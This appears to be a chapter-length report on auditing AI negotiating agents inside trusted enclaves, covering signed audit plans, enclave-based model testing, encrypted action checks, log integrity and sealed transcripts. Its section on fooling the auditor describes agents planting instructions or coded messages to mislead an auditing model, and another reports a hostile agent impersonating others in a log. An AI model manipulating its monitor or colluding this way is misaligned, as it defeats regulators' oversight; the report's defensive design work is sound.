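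The bill, the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee when it was introduced. According to the office's section-by-section explanation (2026), courts would have to keep a public docket with basic facts about every order, sealed or not, including its date, type, the suspected crime and the agency involved. Anyone could challenge a seal, and the government would pay the costs of those who won. The docket would be similar to Smith's cover sheet. It couldn't prove that a request stayed within its order, but the bill would require every court to fill one in, and no cryptographic protocol can impose that requirement.

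## Putting the auditor inside the enclave: signed audit plans and sealed transcripts

A public ledger can carry a proof that a price is below a cap, but judging whether two agents fixed prices requires reading their messages. Another AI model could read the whole conversation inside an enclave and release only a verdict. Researchers have built roughly similar systems to monitor chatbots, test models and screen agents' actions, and the same methods could be adapted to a negotiation.

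### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* starts with an AI company that wants to search its customers' conversations for misuse, such as attempts to make a biological weapon. The customers can't tell whether the company is also searching for political opinions, because the same software can do both and only the instructions differ. The accompanying paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), proposes fixing the instructions in advance.

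1. The company and the customer write a plan that lists the data going in, every step of the analysis and what may come out. The steps are short programs and prompts for a named open model, which either side can download and test. Both sides sign the plan.
2. An enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. The private key is tied to that chip and that program, so only a fresh start of the same verified program can recover it.
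3. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key. It stores the result but can't read it.
4. To search the logs, the company sends the enclave the plan, the encrypted logs and a question. The enclave checks the question against the plan and never runs one that is out of scope.
5. An ordinary program filters the answer. It can limit the output to a yes or no, so that each run releases at most one bit whatever the model does.

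Neither side can widen the scope alone, because any change needs new signatures from both. In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional company called OpenBrain may ask only how many are about work and how many are personal. The company receives the totals but not the messages.

The prototype runs in a real enclave, but it is only a demonstration. Visitors can log in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase the audit plans. No determined opponent has tried to break the prototype, and *Auditor-in-a-Box* reports no error rates.

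After a false alarm, the accused party can appeal inside the enclave, either by correcting the data or by proposing another question whose answer would clear them. For example, an apparent reference to a public figure might turn out to be the name of an internal product. A public log records every appeal, so others can see if a party keeps making small changes until the alarm stops.

The post's claim that this procedure should settle "basically any dispute" is too optimistic for a negotiation, because it depends on a wrongly accused party always having evidence that clears it. If the model mistakes an agent's remark about next year's production for a signal to a rival, there may be no document that shows what the agent meant.

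### A secret test for a secret model

An auditor may want to test an agent before it negotiates. The developer won't hand over the model, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions in case the developer uses them to cheat. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model and the test questions into an enclave.

1. The developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
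2. The enclave runs the test in a closed-off area, so that neither side's files can interfere with the rest of the program.
3. It publishes one overall score, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the program compares its hash with the audited one. The user receives an attestation that ties each reply to that score.

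An inventor could use the last step to require the investor's agent to be a model that has passed a test of honest dealing. The investor would not have to reveal which model it was.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compressed to fit into an Amazon enclave. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
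|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the graphics processor. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference came from using ordinary processors. The paper's figure of 21.7 times leaves out the enclave's share. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

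A test score measures a model's usual behaviour on a fixed set of questions. An agent with a good score could still accept a terrible offer or join a cartel, so a regulator would also want to check the negotiation itself.

### Auditing under encryption

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, which checks an agent's actions without an enclave. Suppose an office agent may read its company's internal prices but may send a customer only the public quotation. To judge an email, an outside auditor needs to know the agent's instructions and where the figures came from, both of which the company wants to keep private.

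SealCall's software on the company's side turns the instructions, the proposed email and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The auditor's server compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The company's software decrypts the scores and blocks the email if it is too similar to an unsafe example.

The researchers tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions from public data. At its best setting, it wrongly blocked 11% of the safe actions and, judging from its F1 score of 0.840, caught about 83% of the unsafe ones. Each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on a laptop processor, or 0.66 seconds including preparation. Encryption changed none of the 760 decisions the researchers checked. A simpler statistical method was faster and more accurate on the same data, with an F1 score of 0.913.

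SealCall did much worse when only the agent's permission changed. The researchers wrote 80 scenarios, each with a safe and an unsafe version, and worded each version in two ways. The action stayed the same, but the instructions differed on, for example, who could receive it or for what purpose. SealCall didn't get all four answers right in any scenario. This matters for negotiations because a $5 million offer may be proper if the principal approved it and a breach of duty otherwise.

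SealCall also gives an outsider little assurance, because it protects the company from the auditor. The company's own software prepares the numbers, decrypts the scores and decides what to block. A company that wanted to hide a cartel could submit a different conversation. A regulator could demand an attestation of that software, but this would again require an enclave.

### Records that look right and are wrong

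Even an honest auditor can judge only the record it receives. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit must establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether anyone has altered the evidence. Only two of the approaches they compared gave any protection against later changes to the record.

They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. The scan did not measure record-keeping, but 64% of the weaknesses involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. A system that an attacker can hijack this way is unlikely to produce a reliable log.

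A detailed log can still lack a fact the auditor needs. If a rule requires an agent to get approval before offering more than $5 million, and the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues classify such cases as "undecidable", separate from compliance and violation. Better records need not slow an agent down much. One system they describe checks each action before it happens and adds a signed entry to the log, which typically takes 8.3 milliseconds.

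In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) show how a log can mislead. They built a clinical research system in which each agent runs in its own container and all messages pass through a relay that keeps a log. After the system passed its own tests, they replaced one agent with a hostile program and tried eleven kinds of attack, 100 times each.

The hostile agent failed in all 500 attempts to get around the relay or break its routing rules, but succeeded in all 600 attempts at the other attacks. It read other agents' messages and the log, and it impersonated another agent. The log listed all 100 impersonated messages under the false name because the relay accepted the sender's name written in each message without checking it.

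The researchers gave each agent its own credential and changed the relay to identify senders by their credentials. Together with some other fixes, this took about 80 lines of code and added about a quarter of a millisecond per message. The new version blocked every attack, including one extra kind that the old system could not block.

An NDAI zone with the same flaw would let the investor's agent insert a message in which the inventor's agent appeared to accept a low price. The attestation would be genuine, and an auditor who read the transcript would blame the wrong agent.

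### An NDAI zone with a regulator's check

Bottazzi and Park summarise an NDAI zone in a few lines of code. The version below adds a regulator's check.

```
def audited_zone(inventor_agent, investor_agent, plan):
    deal, transcript = run_negotiation(inventor_agent, investor_agent)
    verdict = check(plan.rules, deal, transcript)   # "pass", "fail" or "refer"
    send_to_regulator(verdict)

    if plan.keep_all or verdict != "pass":
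        store(seal(transcript, plan.custodians))
    erase(transcript)

    if deal is None:
        return "no deal"
    if verdict == "pass":
        return deal
    return "held for review"
```

The inventor, the investor and the regulator sign the plan before the talks. It sets out the rules, names the model that checks compliance and the custodians who will hold the keys, and includes a setting called `keep_all`. If `keep_all` is on, the enclave keeps a sealed transcript of every session; otherwise, it keeps one only if the check raises a concern.

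| Talks | Verdict | Principals receive | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Pass | The contract | Erased, or sealed if `keep_all` is on |
| Deal | Fail or refer | "Held for review" | Sealed, with the contract |
| No deal | Pass | "No deal" | Erased, or sealed if `keep_all` is on |
| No deal | Fail or refer | "No deal" | Sealed |

The regulator always receives the verdict, but it does not learn the terms or whether the talks succeeded unless someone opens the transcript. The enclave could also publish a commitment to the result, much as the enclave in *zk-Agreements* (2025) evaluates private terms and publishes only proofs or commitments.

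The check should return "fail" only when an ordinary program can establish a violation, such as a price above a legal cap. Collusion is a matter of judgment, so if a language model flags possible collusion, the check should return "refer", which sends the case to a person. It should also return "refer" if the record lacks a fact that a rule depends on.

As with agents that raise their own alarms, most referrals would probably be false. If 10 of 1,000 sessions broke a rule, a check with SealCall's error rates would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 111 of the 990 innocent sessions. A regulator would need enough staff to clear the false referrals quickly, because honest companies would be waiting for their contracts.

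The audit plan must be part of what the hardware measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of the enclaves WhatsApp uses for AI features such as message summaries. The reviewers found several flaws, which Meta fixed, that undermined users' privacy, and they concluded that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". If the machine's owner could supply the plan's rules after the measurement, it could replace them with rules that every contract passes, and the attestation would still look normal.

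### Who can open a sealed transcript

To seal a transcript, the enclave could encrypt it with a new random key, split the key into three shares and erase its own copy. Any two shares would restore the key. The regulator, a court registry and an independent custodian could hold one each. The investor must not hold one, because it would then need only one accomplice to read the transcript.

The inventor could store the encrypted file, and the regulator could keep its hash. An inventor who had behaved badly might destroy the file, but the hash would show that it had existed, and the rules could count the missing file against the inventor. Cankaya's design for inspecting data centres divides evidence in a similar way.

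Two custodians could still combine their shares in secret, as two organisations could have done in the Danish auction. *Auditor-in-a-Box* avoids this by tying the key to one program on one chip, so nobody can decrypt anything outside that program. But if the chip failed, the evidence would be lost, and an attacker who broke into the chip would have the key.

The plan should also state what justifies opening a transcript and how much comes out.

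| Event | Who must agree | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is "fail" or "refer" | The regulator and the independent custodian | The passages relevant to the rule in question, for the regulator's reviewer |
| One side sues the other | The court and one other custodian | An answer to a specific question, or the full text if the court orders it |
| Both principals suspect that an agent malfunctioned | Both principals and two custodians | Each principal's own instructions and its agent's messages, without the other side's secrets |
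| The agreed date passes with no dispute | Nobody | Nothing, and the custodians destroy their shares |

The last rule needs an exception, because the parties may have a legal duty to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit.

Such a transcript could help settle the dispute over the heat-resistant metal. The court could have a program in an enclave check the transcript and report only whether the inventor's agent named the metal. A yes would support the claim of theft, and a no would support the investor's account that its own laboratory discovered the metal. Neither side would have to show the court its other secrets, although a judge might want an expert to read the passage in case the program made a mistake.

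### What a sealed copy costs the inventor

A sealed copy can leak, and the risk may deter inventors. Neither the NDAI paper nor these audit proposals estimate the resulting loss. The calculation below is a new, unpublished extension of the NDAI model.

Let f be the probability that the talks fail, and q the probability that a sealed copy leaks while the secret is still valuable. As before, ω is the invention's value and α₀ the fraction of it that the inventor could earn alone. The calculation assumes the following:

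- The talks are equally likely to fail whatever the invention is worth.
- A leak after failed talks destroys everything the inventor could have earned alone.
- A leak after a sale costs the inventor nothing, because the investor has already paid.
- The enclave is secure during the talks, and the inventor cares only about the average result.

An inventor who stays away earns α₀ω. One who enters gets the NDAI price, (1 + α₀)ω/2, if the talks succeed. If they fail, the inventor keeps α₀ω unless the copy leaks. Entering therefore pays if

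(1 − f)(1 + α₀)/2 + f(1 − q)α₀ > α₀,

which simplifies to

q < (1 − f)(1 − α₀)/(2fα₀).

The table gives the highest leak probability at which the inventor still enters.

| Chance that the talks fail | α₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.5 | α₀ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | Any | 50% |
| 50% | Any | 50% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 22% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

For the invention worth 0.8, with α₀ = 0.5 and half of all talks failing, entering the enclave raises the inventor's average earnings by 0.1. A 1% chance that the sealed transcript leaks reduces that gain by only 0.002, or 2%. In the case at the bottom right of the table, the inventor has little to gain from a sale and will probably leave without one, so even a 1% risk of a leak would keep them out of the enclave.

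The risk of a leak depends on how the key is split among the three custodians. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.7% chance of getting the two shares needed to open the transcript, which is slightly more than the most reluctant inventor would accept. Requiring all three shares would make a leak much less likely, but then a court couldn't open the transcript if any custodian had lost its share.

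Turning `keep_all` off helps more. If the check wrongly flags 11% of honest sessions, an honest inventor leaves a sealed copy behind only 11% of the time, and the tolerable leak probability in the corner case rises from 0.6% to about 5.5%. But the enclave then erases the transcript whenever the check misses a violation, which would happen for about one violation in six at SealCall's error rate. It would also erase most of the evidence for private disputes like the one over the metal.

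Repeated pitches add to the risk. An inventor who fails with nine investors while `keep_all` is on leaves nine copies. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, there is an 8.6% chance that at least one does. The custodians could reduce that chance by destroying their shares sooner.

Nobody has good data on q. The formula also probably overstates the damage, since a leak might reach someone who can't use the invention. If a leak cost the inventor only half of what they could earn alone, every percentage in the table would double, up to 100%.

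### Can the negotiators fool the auditor?

The agents write the text the auditing model reads, so they can try to manipulate the model. A message might contain an instruction to report that everything is lawful, or describe a division of customers as a delivery schedule. Because the auditing model is open, the companies can test such messages on their own copy until one works.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests that the plan list several models, from which the enclave picks one at random. A message that fools only one of five models would then work a fifth of the time. Models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, which would raise the companies' chance of success. The post also suggests that each side install its own filter to detect manipulation and keep it hidden, so that the other side can't practise against it.

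Those filters work because a monitor and the party it monitors are opponents. Two companies that are fixing prices both want the check to pass, so neither has a reason to install a good filter, and the regulator would have to supply one.

The regulator could also use a model that the companies have never seen. They would then have to trust that it wasn't sending their secrets to the regulator through its choice of verdict. With only three possible verdicts, it could send at most about 1.6 bits per session.

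None of these measures will catch every coded message, which is an argument for keeping transcripts instead of erasing them after one audit. A model available in two years might recognise a signal between two agents that today's model misses. If the custodians still hold the key, the regulator could have an enclave run the new model on old transcripts under the original rules.

### What a verdict gives away

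A limit of one or two bits protects a long document well but a short secret poorly. If the inventor's secret is which metallic element to use, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it, because only about 90 elements are metals. A regulator who could keep changing the rules and rerunning the check could therefore learn the secret without seeing the transcript. To prevent this, the plan should fix the questions and allow each only once.

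Researchers who study access to AI models face the same problem. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting outside evaluators examine the internal workings of a company's model inside protected hardware, with output controls that limit how much they can extract. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the evaluation tools.

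The principals can learn something from the verdict too. Suppose one rule concerns technology with military uses. If the investor saw "fail" after the talks collapsed, it would learn that the inventor's metal probably has such a use. So in the program above, both principals see only "no deal" after failed talks, whatever the verdict. If the negotiation succeeds but the check delays their contract, they find out about the delay, because otherwise they could not appeal.

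### Could a regulator abuse its access?

One reader of Gloria Z's post on monitoring AI data centres urged people not to build such systems, arguing that privacy-preserving monitoring could easily lead to monitoring that destroys privacy. Another replied that users of ordinary chatbots already share intimate details with large companies, with little protection against misuse, so a confidential service would be an improvement.

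Both points apply to negotiations. The audited enclave gives a regulator much less than complete logs would, but more than an NDAI zone that erases everything, because the regulator receives a verdict on every session and may be able to obtain the transcript. The objection is therefore stronger when the alternative is complete deletion.

Signatures are a good safeguard only for parties who can refuse to sign. An AI company's customer can take its business elsewhere if the company demands a broader plan, but a lender that needs the regulator's licence cannot refuse, and the regulator could add new rules every year. Spreading the key among custodians and recording every opening on a public ledger would help to expose secret searches, but legislation and the courts would have to limit what the regulator may ask for.

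### The agreement made somewhere else

Two companies could pass the check and then make another agreement by telephone. *Auditor-in-a-Box* distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that a stated process is running, from a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else is going on. An attestation can provide the positive kind, but for the negative kind the post relies on human auditors with access to a company's whole system. It cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has sent a tester to work inside Anthropic. The auditors would return periodically to confirm that the automatic checks were still connected to the real system and to look for new questions to ask.

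Even such an auditor can't overhear two executives talking in a restaurant. But some hidden agreements depend on technology, and cryptographers have found a way to rule out one kind. The owner of a secret key can lock it inside an enclave that permits only certain uses, while everyone else assumes the owner can use it freely. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a proof that a key is not locked up this way.

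Suppose two manufacturers sign every price quotation with a company key. They could secretly move both keys into an enclave whose program refuses to sign any quotation below $100. Cartels often collapse because a member undercuts the agreed price, but neither of these companies could.

A proof of complete knowledge shows that somebody has seen, or could have seen, the whole key in readable form. *Liquefaction* (2024) explains the most practical method.

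1. The owner runs a special program on a device with an enclave, such as a phone.
2. The program displays the secret key on the owner's screen.
3. The enclave signs an attestation that it has displayed the secret key that matches a particular public key.

The owner may now have a copy of the key, so no enclave can guarantee that the key will be used to sign only certain quotations. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out that a lock of this kind stops working once the key has leaked. The regulator could publish a list of keys that have passed, and customers could accept only quotations signed with those keys. Checking a proof on the Ethereum blockchain costs about 1.5 million units of gas, the network's measure of computing work, or roughly 70 times as much as a simple payment. The regulator could avoid that cost by checking the proofs itself.

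The manufacturers could still agree to charge $100, but each could again undercut the other, which makes the cartel less stable. The proof doesn't cover other ways to enforce the agreement, such as a deposit that a member forfeits if it cuts its prices. A broken enclave could also produce a false proof, just as it could forge any other attestation.

A regulator should demand these proofs only for keys that sign prices or contracts. An NDAI zone depends on keeping secrets inside an enclave, and a rule that every key must be readable outside the enclave would also expose the keys that protect the inventor's metal.
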